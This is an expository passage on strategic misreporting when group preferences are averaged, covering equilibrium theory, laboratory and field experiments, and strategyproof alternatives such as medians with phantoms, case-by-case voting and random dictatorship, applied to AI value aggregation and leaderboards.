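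They tested the rule in 2015 with 135 Columbia University students. Each committee had two groups, with one member against two, two against three, or two against four. Each student had four balls to distribute among four urns and earned 100 points for every urn in which their group had more balls than the other. Students played ten rounds without communication and then ten in which they could chat with their own group. Students kept the same role throughout, but the experimenters reshuffled the committees after every round.

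The minority won between 24 and 33 percent of the urns, depending on the group sizes and whether the students could chat. When two members faced three, the minority won about 33 percent both with and without chat. The predictions were 33 percent with chat and 25 percent without, but the result without chat was not statistically significantly different from its prediction. When the minority was half the size of the majority, it won close to the predicted 25 percent.

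The students came this close without playing the predicted strategies. In the rounds without chat, at least 40 percent of the choices in every group differed from the prediction. But nearly all minority members understood that they had to concentrate their balls, and only 7 of 48 ever used more than two urns. In one chat, majority members decided that their opponents weren't clever enough to put four balls in each of two urns, so they spread their own balls evenly. The minority did put four balls in each of two urns, and won both.

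Casella and colleagues also calculated that the minority would still have won between 16 and 28 percent of the urns if the majority had known how often the minority made each choice and had responded optimally. Reshuffling the committees helped the minority, however, because it changed who was in the minority from round to round. A fixed minority facing the same opponents might be easier to predict.

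The result supports the idea behind the averaging game's mixed-strategy equilibrium more than it supports the equilibrium's specific numbers. Minority members in the laboratory could see that they should concentrate their balls, and it hardly mattered exactly how they did it. With vectors, though, members have to work out that they should report 121.8° or −141.8° when they want 170°, and then all use the same coin flip to choose between the two.

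### What randomizing means when the reports are final

A developer might collect reports once, average them and build the result into every car. That game is played only once, so it isn't obvious what a probability of 60 percent refers to.

Taken literally, the equilibrium means that the minority's leaders choose their report with a random device. They could, but they have no strong reason to use the right probabilities, because both reports are equally good for the minority. It would lose nothing by always choosing the same one, as long as the majority didn't expect it. The 60 percent probability only keeps the majority from changing its report. Osborne and Rubinstein show how odd this can be with a game between a night guard and an officer. At equilibrium, a harsher punishment for sleeping on duty doesn't change how often the guard sleeps, but only makes the officer inspect less often.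 They also object that people who randomize on purpose usually do it to influence others, and that a child playing matching pennies is mostly trying to guess or mislead the opponent.

People may not choose in the predicted proportions either. In another game in the notes, each player chooses option A a third of the time in equilibrium, but 65 percent of 2,049 people in one role chose it.

A second reading treats the probabilities as beliefs. The minority makes a definite choice, but the majority doesn't know which, and thinks one pull is 60 percent likely and the other 40 percent. Milchtaich also treats a mixed strategy as a description of a player's choice, which need not involve any random device. This reading suits a single aggregation best, since it requires only uncertainty about the other side. But as Osborne and Rubinstein note, it predicts little, because any choice that is a best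 response to the beliefs is consistent with it. It also doesn't explain why the majority should assign exactly 60 percent to one pull when it has never faced this opponent.

A choice that looks random may have a hidden reason. Osborne and Rubinstein describe players who act on private information that seems irrelevant to the game, such as their mood. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) cites a theorem by John Harsanyi as a similar defense of mixed-strategy equilibria. In the averaging game, the minority's leaders might care slightly more about one feature than the majority realizes and choose their pull accordingly, which would look like a coin toss to the majority. Osborne and Rubinstein warn that such equilibria are fragile, because a change in the hidden factor changes how often people make each choice.

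The probabilities can also stand for frequencies. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, describes a steady state in which members of a large population play the same game repeatedly, with either fixed proportions choosing each action or each member randomizing. This could apply if hundreds of cities each held a similar consultation, with 60 percent of the minorities pulling one way and 40 percent the other, but it does not apply to a single national survey. The members of one minority cannot split 60 to 40 either, because their pulls would partly cancel. Such a split can work in elections, where Laslier (2000), in *Interpretation of electoral mixed strategies*, reads a party's mixed strategy as a vague platform that combines several policies, with each voter associating the party with one of them.

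A single aggregation has two possible results. At 170°, the minority wins 19 percent of disputes with the more likely pull and 25 percent with the other, so its expected share of 21 percent describes both results fairly well. At 180°, it wins 23 percent either way. At these angles, the coin mostly affects which disputes the minority wins. One pull might give it the cases about pedestrians and passengers, and the other the cases about young and old. At 150°, the coin also has a large effect on how many disputes it wins, 8 percent with one pull and 28 percent with the other.

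### Repeated rounds

If the developer collects new reports every month, the groups can respond to each other. Above the threshold, groups that keep choosing their best responses can't settle on fixed reports, because those reports would be a pure-strategy equilibrium and none exists.

Such adjustment also need not lead to the mixed-strategy equilibrium. Suppose the groups follow the cycle of best replies for α = 0.4 and φ = 170°, and the machine acts on the new aggregate vector after every move. In the long run, the minority wins about a third of disputes after its own moves and none after the majority's. Its average is about 16 percent, compared with 21 percent at the mixed-strategy equilibrium and 11 percent under honest reporting.

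More gradual learning can cycle too. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts Lloyd Shapley's 1964 proof of this for fictitious play, in which each player gives the best response to everything the others have done so far. In Shapley's game, which resembles rock-paper-scissors, play cycles and never converges to the only equilibrium. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) cites a broader result by Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, who showed that under a standard family of learning rules in finite games, only pure-strategy equilibria can be stable and attract play from nearby.

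In zero-sum games, such as the averaging game at complete opposition with cosine payoffs, the long-run frequencies more reliably approach an equilibrium. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) states the standard result for games with finitely many strategies. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by always using the strategy that turned out best. If the players' total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, even if their round-by-round strategies never settle. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reviews newer learning rules whose round-by-round strategies also converge in these games. They may converge to a mixed strategy, so the reports themselves can keep changing.

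Laboratory experiments with people show some of both patterns. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) had groups of eight play games like rock-paper-scissors in continuous time, with each person always matched against the whole group. When players could adjust only slowly, the mix of strategies went through distinct cycles in the direction that standard learning models predict. They also report in the abstract that average play was fairly close to the equilibrium.

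An average over time protects the minority only if the machine acts on each round's reports separately. Suppose a developer pools two years of monthly reports into a single average to reduce noise, and the minority, completely opposed to the majority, has tossed its fair coin every month. Its pulls to either side would largely cancel, as they do when members toss separate coins. The pooled vector would then point close to the majority's ideal, and the minority would lose most of its influence.

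### Harmful instability or shared power

Miller (1983) argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* that the lack of a stable outcome can be an advantage, although economists and political scientists often treat it as a defect. The patterns of preferences that pluralist theorists consider good for democracy are largely the ones that make majority decisions unstable. People who lose one vote have a reason to keep taking part if they might win a later one, so unstable decisions may help keep the political system stable.

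The averaging game resembles Miller's argument in that the minority loses every dispute when there is a pure-strategy equilibrium and wins some when there is none, but its instability has a different source. Miller's argument is about majorities that shift from issue to issue, so a group that loses on one question can find new allies on the next. In *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, Miller (1992) proves that a cycle of majority preferences rules out permanent losers, and also notes that a society split into two completely opposed blocs has both permanent winners and permanent losers. The averaging game loses its pure-strategy equilibrium precisely when the groups are close to that kind of split. The minority then has no one to win over, and it gains only by hiding which way it will push the average.

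Instability also doesn't favor good decisions. *Does "Social Choice" Theory Support Heightened Judicial Review?*, a Law & Liberty article, points out that shifting majorities can overturn good laws as easily as bad ones. In the averaging game, some of the minority's victories harm both groups. Whenever the minority makes its less likely pull, the machine does the opposite of what both groups want in every case where they agree. At 150° they agree on one choice in six, and there is an 18 percent chance that the machine gets all of those wrong and, if the reports are final, keeps getting them wrong.

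The reports would mislead a developer who took them at face value, as they would at the pure-strategy equilibrium. But a developer who knew the groups were playing this equilibrium could work out what the minority wanted by reversing the majority's report.

How serious this is depends on the opposition angle. At 150°, the minority wins disputes that make up about 9.5 percent of all choices, and on average the machine goes against both groups in another 3 percent. The minority would win more than twice as many disputes if everyone were honest, so describing the outcome as shared power overstates the minority's influence. At 180°, the groups disagree on every choice, so the machine can't go against both, and the minority would win no disputes if everyone were honest. Shared power is a much better description in that case, provided that the minority is organized enough to act on a single secret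 coin toss.

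## Checking the predictions against how people report

The equilibria described so far assume that people know the rule, work out their best response and care only about the result. Experiments can check these assumptions, most easily when researchers assign participants' preferences and so know who is misreporting. In the laboratory, most people exaggerate when their pay depends on an average. In the few studies outside the laboratory, people exaggerate much less. The laboratory experiments used numbers and budgets, for which a pure-strategy equilibrium exists, so they do not test whether groups would randomize or cycle, as the model of averaged preference vectors predicts.

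### Dividing a budget in the laboratory

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had groups of five participants divide 100 units of money among three projects. The 120 participants were mainly students in Karlsruhe. The experiment assigned each participant an ideal budget and paid them more the closer the group's budget came to it. An exact match paid 2 euros in a round, while a budget whose differences from the ideal added up to 30 units across the three projects paid 32 cents.

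Half the groups used the mean of the five reports. The other half used a normalized median, which takes the median amount for each project and then scales all three amounts to total 100. For example, medians of 10, 10 and 60 become 12.5, 12.5 and 75. This scaling means the rule is not strategyproof. For each set of ideal budgets, the groups played five rounds in which participants knew only their own ideal. Later in the session, they played three more rounds with the same set, in which participants knew everyone's ideal. After each round, participants saw the group's budget but not the individual reports.

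The experiment used four sets of ideals. For each set and each rule, Puppe and Rollmann picked the equilibrium they thought people were most likely to find. They chose the ideals so that the predicted budget was the same under both rules.

| | Mean | Normalized median |
|---|---|---|
| Group budget exactly as predicted at equilibrium | 2.8% | 13.5% |
| Group budget exactly as truthful reports would make it | 0% | 13.5% |
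| Efficient group budget, all rounds | 69.8% | 76.7% |
| Efficient group budget when participants knew everyone's ideals | 64.8% | 88.9% |
| Average earnings per person and round | 33 cents | 39 cents |

A budget is efficient if no other budget would be better for someone without being worse for someone else. The two 13.5 percent figures describe almost the same rounds, because truthful reporting is the predicted equilibrium under the median in two of the four sets.

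The median's lead in efficiency is clear only in the rounds where participants knew everyone's ideals. Its lead in earnings is partly due to the pay formula, which pays far more for an exact match than for a near miss. When Puppe and Rollmann instead compared the total distance between the budgets and the ideals, the median still did better, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

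Under the mean, participants clearly understood that reporting truthfully was not in their interest. Only 5.7 percent of reports were truthful, excluding the one role in which the truth was the predicted report. When participants knew only their own ideals, the share fell from 21 percent in the first round to 2 percent in the fifth. About 36 percent of all reports matched the prediction exactly, and 49 percent came within 10 percent of it.

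People did worse when the best report was hard to work out. In one set, a participant wanted to split the money 30, 15 and 55 among three projects. The predicted report was to give everything to the first project, because three others were already giving everything to the third. Only 11 percent of the reports in that set matched the prediction, but 28 percent were best responses to the previous round's result, so some participants were reasoning strategically without finding the equilibrium.

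Behavior under the median is harder to interpret. Truthful reporting was part of the predicted equilibrium for 18 of the 20 roles, yet only 19 percent of reports were truthful. Most of the false reports weren't attempts to gain anything. About 60 percent of all reports were best responses if everyone else was truthful, because many participants could not change the result and a false report didn't hurt them. Participants whose report could decide the budget were truthful 30 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the rest. In two of the sets, one participant could have gained from a subtle misreport, but nobody in that role found it. Some people wrote afterwards that they had just tried to irritate the others. A tester who finds many false reports therefore can't conclude that the rule rewards false reporting.

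### Why groups miss the predicted result

Under the mean, more than a third of reports matched the prediction, but fewer than 3 percent of group budgets did. A group hits the predicted budget exactly only if all five members make the predicted report or their mistakes cancel out. If each member independently made the predicted report 36 percent of the time, all five would do so in only 0.6 percent of rounds. Even at 80 percent each, two thirds of the groups would miss.

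A participant can also lose money by reporting honestly. In the first set of ideals, the predicted reports produce a budget of (20, 20, 60), which is the first participant's ideal. At equilibrium, this participant reports giving everything to the third project. If they instead report (20, 20, 60) honestly while the other four exaggerate as predicted, the budget becomes (24, 24, 52), and their pay falls from 2 euros to 48 cents.

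Requiring exact matches is a strict test, though. In the same set, five truthful reports would give a budget of about (23, 23, 54), close to the predicted one. The individual reports differ greatly between the two cases, but people exaggerate in different directions, so much of the exaggeration cancels out. Someone who looked only at the final budget could miss the misreporting. Similarly, in the storable-votes experiment, the minority won about as often as predicted even though many individual choices did not match the theory.

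### Averages, trimmed averages and medians of a single number

The best report is easier to find when people report a single number. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, ran an early experiment in which the average of the participants' votes set the quantity of a public good. They found only moderate misreporting, and the results lay between the average of honest votes and the equilibrium.

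Later experiments found more strategic reporting. In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018) gave students in Milan ideal numbers between 0 and 20 and paid them according to how close the average of 21 reports came to their ideal. At equilibrium, everyone with an ideal below 10 reports 0 and everyone with an ideal above 10 reports 20. Among participants who knew how the ideals were distributed, 44 percent of reports were at the predicted end of the scale and 9 percent were exactly truthful.

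Of the people with extreme ideals, 58 percent reported the predicted end of the scale, compared with only 23 percent of those near the middle. Yet people near the middle had more to gain, since someone with an ideal of 9 who reports 0 lowers the average by 0.43, while someone with an ideal of 1 lowers it by only 0.05. People near the middle may have held back because they couldn't be sure which side of their ideal the average would fall on. The counting method also favors the theory, since a person who wants 1 and reports 0 counts as strategic despite the tiny misreport.

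Many organizations try to discourage exaggeration by trimming, which means dropping the highest and lowest reports before averaging the rest. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, argue that this doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five people want 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. With trimming, the predicted reports are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, the same as under the plain mean. The rule drops one 0 and one 100, and the result is 33. An extreme report affects the result even when the rule drops it, because a more moderate report would have been counted in place of one of the remaining reports. The incentive disappears only when trimming leaves just the median.

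Trimming also makes the predicted result more extreme. In this example, the prediction is 40 under the plain mean, 33 with trimming and 25 under the median. These predictions use strong equilibria because any five identical reports are an ordinary pure-strategy equilibrium under trimming or the median.

Louis and colleagues tested this with 135 students in Cyprus, who played up to 80 rounds in changing groups of five on a scale from 1 to 100.

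| Average distance | Mean | Mean without the highest and lowest report | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the result to the equilibrium prediction | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| From the result to what truthful reports would give | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| From the result to the center of the scale | 15.6 | 20.3 | 31.1 |
| From a person's report to their ideal | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |

Dropping the highest and lowest reports barely reduced misreporting. Under the two averaging rules, a blend weighted 77 percent on the equilibrium prediction and 23 percent on the truthful result best described the results. Under the median, the person with the middle ideal reported almost truthfully, differing from that ideal by 2.8 points on average. People with the most extreme ideals misreported about as much as they did under the mean, probably because their reports hardly ever affected the outcome.

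Equilibrium therefore predicts results much better here than the exact matches in Karlsruhe suggest, partly because a distance measure counts near misses as partly right. The participants in Cyprus also had an easier task, because they knew everyone's ideals, saw one another's reports live and could revise their own for at least 20 seconds, whereas the Karlsruhe groups saw only the resulting budget after each round. The differences between the rules would probably be smaller in an ordinary group, since Louis and colleagues deliberately chose ideals for which the rules should disagree. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the published version, again finds persistent exaggeration but adds that trimming promotes efficiency.

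### Ski judges and campus projects

Professional judges exaggerate on a much smaller scale. In freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform tricks in a snow channel, each judge scores a run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the plain average of five scores. Since then, panels have had six or seven judges, and the organizers drop the highest and lowest scores. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) compares 29,383 scores from before and after the change.

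Under the plain average, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.37 points more than the other judges did for the same run. A judge who cared only about a compatriot's score would have given 100 every time. But freeski judges sign their scores, a head judge watches for outliers, and a reputation for bias could damage a career.

After the change, the favoritism fell to 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across all the data, however, the fall itself is not statistically significant. It is large and significant in men's finals, but in women's finals the estimated favoritism hardly changed. An automatic alert for outlying scores was also introduced a season later, and without a comparison group it is difficult to separate its effect from that of trimming. Trimming may still have worked better here than in the Cyprus experiment. A plausible reason is that the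 published results show dropped scores crossed out, so a biased judge risks public embarrassment, which the students did not.

There was almost no exaggeration in another study outside the laboratory. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in voting over budget allocations*, invited 510 students to divide real donations between a campus bike workshop and a campus garden. Each group of 17 had 100 euros to give, and half the groups used the mean and half the median. Puppe and Rollmann mainly wanted to know whether the rule affects turnout. They expected more people to vote under the mean, because every vote is certain to count a little, while under the median a vote may change nothing. Turnout was 29.0 percent under the mean and 25.9 percent under the median, not a statistically significant difference.

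The votes were also much the same under both rules. About a fifth of voters gave everything, or all but one euro, to a single project. Theory predicts that nearly everyone would do so under the mean. Only 5 of the 74 voters under the mean and 6 of the 66 under the median said afterwards that they had not voted for what they really wanted. Four of the five under the mean had exaggerated sensibly. One of these four wanted 85 euros for the workshop, expected a result of 51 and voted for 100.

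People may be reluctant to admit that they misreported, but the comparison between the rules doesn't depend on what they admit. However, with about 70 people under each rule, the experiment could reliably detect an increase in extreme votes from 20 to 40 percent, but not from 20 to 30 percent. The results therefore contradict the prediction that almost everyone exaggerates, though a sizable minority may still do so.

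The students on campus voted once, had no money of their own at stake and knew little about what others wanted. The laboratory participants played many rounds, saw the results and earned more if they exaggerated well. Researchers also assigned them their ideals, which may make misreporting feel more like a move in a game than a lie. These experiments don't show which difference matters most. A one-off survey such as the Moral Machine resembles the campus vote in most of these respects, so its answers were probably mostly sincere. A repeated consultation among people with money or jobs at stake is more like the laboratory experiments.

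### Applying this to algorithms

None of these participants were dealing with an algorithm that learned from their choices, so any lesson for such systems is an inference. Recommender systems, which pick videos, songs or products for people based on their past choices, resemble the laboratory in that users have a personal stake and soon see how the system responds. But users rarely know the rule, and each mostly affects their own recommendations. Someone who avoids a video to keep similar ones from appearing is misreporting to steer the system, but isn't trying to outweigh other people. The equilibrium calculations for groups don't apply there, even though the recorded choices are misleading in the same way.

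Public leaderboards that rank AI models by visitors' votes are closer to the games studied here, because everyone's votes feed into one ranking. Most visitors have as little to gain from a false vote as the students on campus did. A company with a model on the list has much more to gain and could organize votes for that model.

The freeski study suggests a way to check for this. Krumer and colleagues knew which judges had a reason to be biased and counted how often those judges gave the highest score on the panel. With five judges, an unbiased judge should give the highest score 20 percent of the time, but judges scoring their compatriots did so 28 percent of the time. A leaderboard's operators could compare votes from accounts linked to a company with other people's votes on the same pairs of answers. A gap would not prove dishonesty, because employees may sincerely prefer the style of the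 model they helped build, just as judges may prefer the style of skiing taught in their own country.

### Signs of strategic reporting

The most direct sign of strategic reporting is a gap between what people privately want and what they submit. Outside the laboratory, a tester has to ask for the private preference separately and promise that the answer won't affect the decision. People with honest but extreme opinions will give the same answer both times, so the tester won't mistake them for strategists. But a gap can also appear without strategy when people have more than one standard. One student on campus said he preferred an equal split but voted to give the workshop 80 euros. He saw no reason why either project was better for the community, but said he would probably never use the garden. He expected the workshop to get 70 euros, so the best way to pull the result toward an equal split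 would have been to vote for 0. His vote differed from his stated preference because he was weighing his own interests against other people's, not because he was exaggerating that preference.

Clusters of reports at the ends of the scale are easy to measure, but they are weak evidence of exaggeration because people who honestly hold extreme views produce them too. The campus vote had such clusters even under the median rule, where exaggerating rarely helps. A cluster is stronger evidence if it is larger than the one similar people produce under a rule that doesn't reward exaggeration.

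A change in reports after people learn the rule is much better evidence. The tester can explain the rule to a randomly chosen half of the respondents before they answer. Honest extreme opinions should be equally common in both halves, so if the informed half gives more extreme answers, the explanation has probably caused some people to exaggerate. By a standard calculation, a tester needs about 300 people in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in extreme reports from 20 to 30 percent. The random choice should come after people agree to take part, because knowing the rule might affect who answers. A lack of difference doesn't prove that everyone is honest, since people may have guessed the rule already.

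Reversals between rounds are the evidence most closely tied to the lack of a pure-strategy equilibrium. When two nearly opposed groups keep choosing best responses, the minority's report keeps switching sides, so its weight on one combination of features alternates between positive and negative. Steady extreme opinions can't produce these reversals, but news that changes people's minds can. A survey that reaches different people each month can also show reversals even if nobody changes their mind, so the tester should follow the same respondents.

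Reversals can also occur when a pure-strategy equilibrium exists. Some participants in Karlsruhe said they had accepted a worse result under the mean in one round to mislead the others and gain in the next. Groups that have settled into a pure-strategy equilibrium send the same exaggerated reports every round, so stable reports are not evidence of honesty.

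## Choosing a rule when reports may be strategic

A designer who expects strategic reports can choose a rule under which no one can gain by lying, choose a manipulable rule whose equilibrium is acceptable, or settle for a rule under which lying gains little. Secrecy and limits on reports are weaker defenses. Each choice has drawbacks, and several leave the minority with nothing in the two-group example.

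### Medians

When a group chooses a point on a single scale by taking the median of people's reports, no one can gain by misreporting their ideal. Someone whose ideal is above the median can change the result only by reporting a number below it, which moves the result further from what they want. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies the rules that have this property, called strategyproofness, when preferences are single-peaked and people report only their ideal. They are the generalized median rules, which take the median of the reports and some fixed numbers called phantoms. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) restates the theorem: every strategyproof rule that treats people alike and responds continuously to their reports is a generalized median with n + 1 phantoms for n people. If the rule must also be efficient,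 one phantom must be at each end of the scale. Those two cancel out, which leaves n − 1.

The phantoms determine how much a minority counts. In the driving example, suppose a majority of six people put one third of their weight on passengers and a minority of four put two thirds. The plain median is one third, so a passenger is worth 0.5 pedestrians, as the majority wants. With nine phantoms at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, the median of the 19 numbers is 0.4, and a passenger is worth 0.67 pedestrians. The average also gave 0.67, but only after both groups had exaggerated as much as they could, whereas the phantom median gives it with honest reports. Placing the phantoms is a political decision, because nine phantoms at 1 would give the minority its ideal.

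Evenly spaced phantoms are fair in the sense that, if everyone wants either the top or the bottom of the scale, the result equals the share of people who want the top. Freeman and colleagues prove that, for two options, no other continuous strategyproof rule that treats people alike has this property. On a single scale, a designer can therefore have both honest reports and proportional influence, and coalitions can't profit from lying either.

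Preference vectors with three or more features don't fall on a single scale, so the coordinate-wise median takes the median report on each feature separately. If people want the result to be close to their ideal point, no one can gain by lying on their own, because a lie about any feature can only move that feature's median away from the liar's ideal.

Coalitions can gain by trading across features. Suppose three people have ideal points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), which is 1 unit from each of the first two people. If both of them report (0.5, 0.5), that becomes the median, and each is only 0.71 from the result. Each accepts a worse result on one feature in exchange for a better one on the other, while the third person ends up further away.

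Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, make the strongest argument for this rule. Earlier work had shown that with two features and an odd number of people who care about straight-line distance, only coordinate-wise medians are strategyproof and efficient and treat people equally. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that the total distance between people and the result is then at most √2 · √(n² + 1)/(n + 1) times the smallest possible total, where n is the number of people. This limit is 12 percent above the minimum for three people, and always less than 42 percent above it. No strategyproof rule that treats people equally and doesn't use randomness has a better worst case.

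The designer still has to choose the axes. If they described the same three ideals by the sum and difference of their coordinates, the median would be (0.5, 0.5), the point the coalition wanted.

### The median when only direction matters

The coordinate-wise median is not strategyproof in general when a machine uses only the direction of the aggregate vector. In a constructed example, three people have the true vectors (0.71, 0.71), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.98, 0.2). Honest reports give the median (0.6, 0.2), which points 27° away from the first person's vector. If that person instead reports (0.2, 0.98), the median becomes (0.2, 0.2), which points in exactly their preferred direction. The median's first coordinate is now further from their true value, but the machine's choices depend only on the ratio between the two coordinates, which now matches theirs.

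Feffer and colleagues call the coordinate-wise median strategyproof in their setup, and for two groups it is. The majority's report is the median on every feature, so the minority can't change the result and the majority has no reason to lie. But the majority then wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest, including those the minority would win under honest averaging. Using the median to remove the incentive to lie therefore harms only the minority.

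The coordinate-wise median can also fail to produce a usable answer. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three voters who report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median of these reports is (0, 0, 0), and a machine with those weights would rank all outcomes equally.

The geometric median avoids that problem. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, which here is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as a tug-of-war in which every voter pulls the result toward their report with the same force, however far away it is. The result settles where these pulls cancel, so a minority can't move it wherever they like. A single voter can do that when the rule averages vectors of unlimited length.

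It is still not strategyproof, because a voter can gain by changing the direction of their pull. Suppose one voter reports a point extremely far to the right, a second reports (0, 10), and a third truly wants (0, 0). Three equal pulls cancel only if they are 120° apart. The far-off voter always pulls to the right, so the second voter's pull must be at 120° to that, whatever the third voter reports. The result therefore lies on a fixed line through (0, 10), as long as it does not coincide with any voter's report. If the third voter is honest, the result is (2.89, 5), which is 5.77 from their ideal. By reporting (2.89, 0) instead, they can move it to the nearest point on the line, (4.33, 2.5), which is only 5 away.

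In the two-group example, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median both equal the majority's report. The geometric median stays there because the minority's pull of 0.4 is smaller than the majority's 0.6.

### Voting on each case

A machine could keep everyone's vector instead of combining them and, whenever it faces two options, let each vector vote for the one it scores higher. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that a wide class of such rules is strategyproof, namely those in which a vote for an option never makes that option less likely to be chosen and a unanimous vote decides the case. Exaggerating doesn't help because a vector's vote has the same force however extreme the vector is.

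For the Moral Machine, a case-by-case vote would have made nearly the same decisions as averaging while removing the reason to exaggerate. The averaged vector almost always picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models, and with two options a Borda count is a majority vote. The guarantee that voters gain nothing by exaggerating covers choices between two options. With three or more, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again if voters can rank the options in any order.

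When there are only two uniform groups, majority voting on each case still makes the minority lose every dispute. The designer could use another voting rule, such as following the majority when at least two thirds of the vectors agree and otherwise tossing a coin. This rule is also strategyproof, and a 40 percent minority would win half of its disputes on average. A 30 percent minority would still win none, because a threshold helps only minorities large enough to keep the majority below it.

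### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship draws one participant at random and follows that person's report. No one gains by misreporting, because a report matters only if its author is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. If a minority makes up a share α of the population, one of its members is drawn with probability α, and the minority then wins every dispute. The share of disputed cases it can expect to win is therefore exactly α, whatever the opposition angle.

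Gibbard proved in 1977 that few other rules that use chance are strategyproof. His theorem covers ranked ballots without ties, where voters may hold any ranking and any attitude to risk. Every strategyproof rule of this kind chooses at random among procedures in which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two fixed options can win. For instance, a community could draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. This is strategyproof, but it may force a choice between two options everyone dislikes.

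If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose an option that everyone ranks below another, only lotteries over dictators remain. If the rule must also never choose a lottery when another would be better for everyone, only a single fixed dictator remains. *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms* (Barbera, 1977) similarly shows that a rule that respects unanimity and doesn't leave "too much" to chance is either manipulable or dictatorial.

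Gibbard regarded all these lotteries as "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide. One objection is that they miss opportunities to compromise. Suppose a 40 percent minority's true vector is 120° from the majority's, and each group's payoff is the cosine of the angle between its true vector and the machine's. Under random dictatorship, the majority expects 0.40 and the minority 0.10. A fixed vector between the two, 48° from the majority's, would give them 0.67 and 0.31, so both would prefer it. But if each group cares only about the share of the machine's decisions it agrees with, both are indifferent, because under either method the majority expects to agree with 73 percent and the minority with 60 percent.

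Feffer and colleagues collect other objections to the rule. It ignores everyone except the person drawn. Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should override those of many in momentous decisions, and the ethics of self-driving cars may be one. People may also trust a colleague's judgment more than a random member of the public's, so they may find the procedure unfair even if the result is proportional.

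These objections are strongest against a single draw that fixes the behavior of every car, which would give the minority everything or nothing. The machine could instead draw a new person for each case. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare. Over 1,000 disputed cases, a 40 percent minority would then have a 95 percent chance of winning between about 370 and 430, and no individual would decide more than a few. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that one model with fixed parameters can reproduce the expected effect to any desired accuracy, because its answers are partly random.

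Drawing anew for each case has its own drawbacks. Two cars in identical situations may act differently, and nobody can predict what either will do. A rare, horrifying preference would also sometimes prevail. To prevent that, the designer can exclude certain actions in advance, which gives nobody a reason to lie as long as the exclusions don't depend on the reports.

Random dictatorship can also work badly when some people care much more than others. If one person in a hundred has an enormous stake in a case and the other 99 mildly prefer the opposite, it follows one of the 99 in 99 percent of draws. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of total welfare has no upper limit, though they found that the loss was limited on four real datasets covering kidney allocation, food donations, language-model answers and trolley problems. Majority voting also ignores intensity, but a rule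 that counted it would give people a reason to exaggerate it.

The best argument for random dictatorship, which critics say imposes one person's view, is that averaging imposes the majority's view in every dispute when the averaging game is at a pure-strategy equilibrium. If the designer wants each group to prevail in proportion to its size, random dictatorship is the only rule discussed here that achieves this at every angle.

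### A budget rule with a known equilibrium

Another approach is to let people act strategically in a game whose outcome the designer can predict and defend. Freeman and colleagues do this for budgets, again assuming that people add up the differences project by project. In their game, each person gets one credit per project and may spend any part of it, but only on that project. The budget is divided in proportion to the credits spent.

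The best strategy is simple. If a project is getting less than you want, spend your whole credit on it. If it is getting more, spend nothing. Suppose three people have these ideals:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's ideal | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Person 2's ideal | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Person 3's ideal | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Credits from person 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Credits from person 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
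| Credits from person 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total credits | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Budget | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Nobody wants to change their spending. Person 3, for instance, would like more for project 1 but has no credit left, and the other two projects already get more than person 3 wants.

Freeman and colleagues prove that the game has only one equilibrium budget, whereas the budget games described earlier could have several. They also show how to compute the equilibrium directly from people's ideals, with a procedure called the independent-markets rule:

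1. For n people, place n + 1 phantoms at 0, s, 2s, ..., ns on every project's scale, starting with s = 0.
2. For each project, take the median of the phantoms and the amounts people want.
3. Increase s until the medians add up to 100 percent.

In the example this happens at s = 20 percent, when the phantoms are at 0, 20, 40 and 60 and the medians are 40, 40 and 20. The rule is strategyproof, so people can report their ideals. A lie might shift the phantoms in the liar's favor, but Freeman and colleagues prove that this gain never outweighs the liar's loss from distorting the medians.

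The rule is also proportional. If six people want all the money for one project, three for a second and one for a third, the projects get 60, 30 and 10 percent. The rule that minimizes the total distance between the budget and the budgets people want is strategyproof too, but when 100 people want everything for one project and 99 want everything for another, it gives the first project everything.

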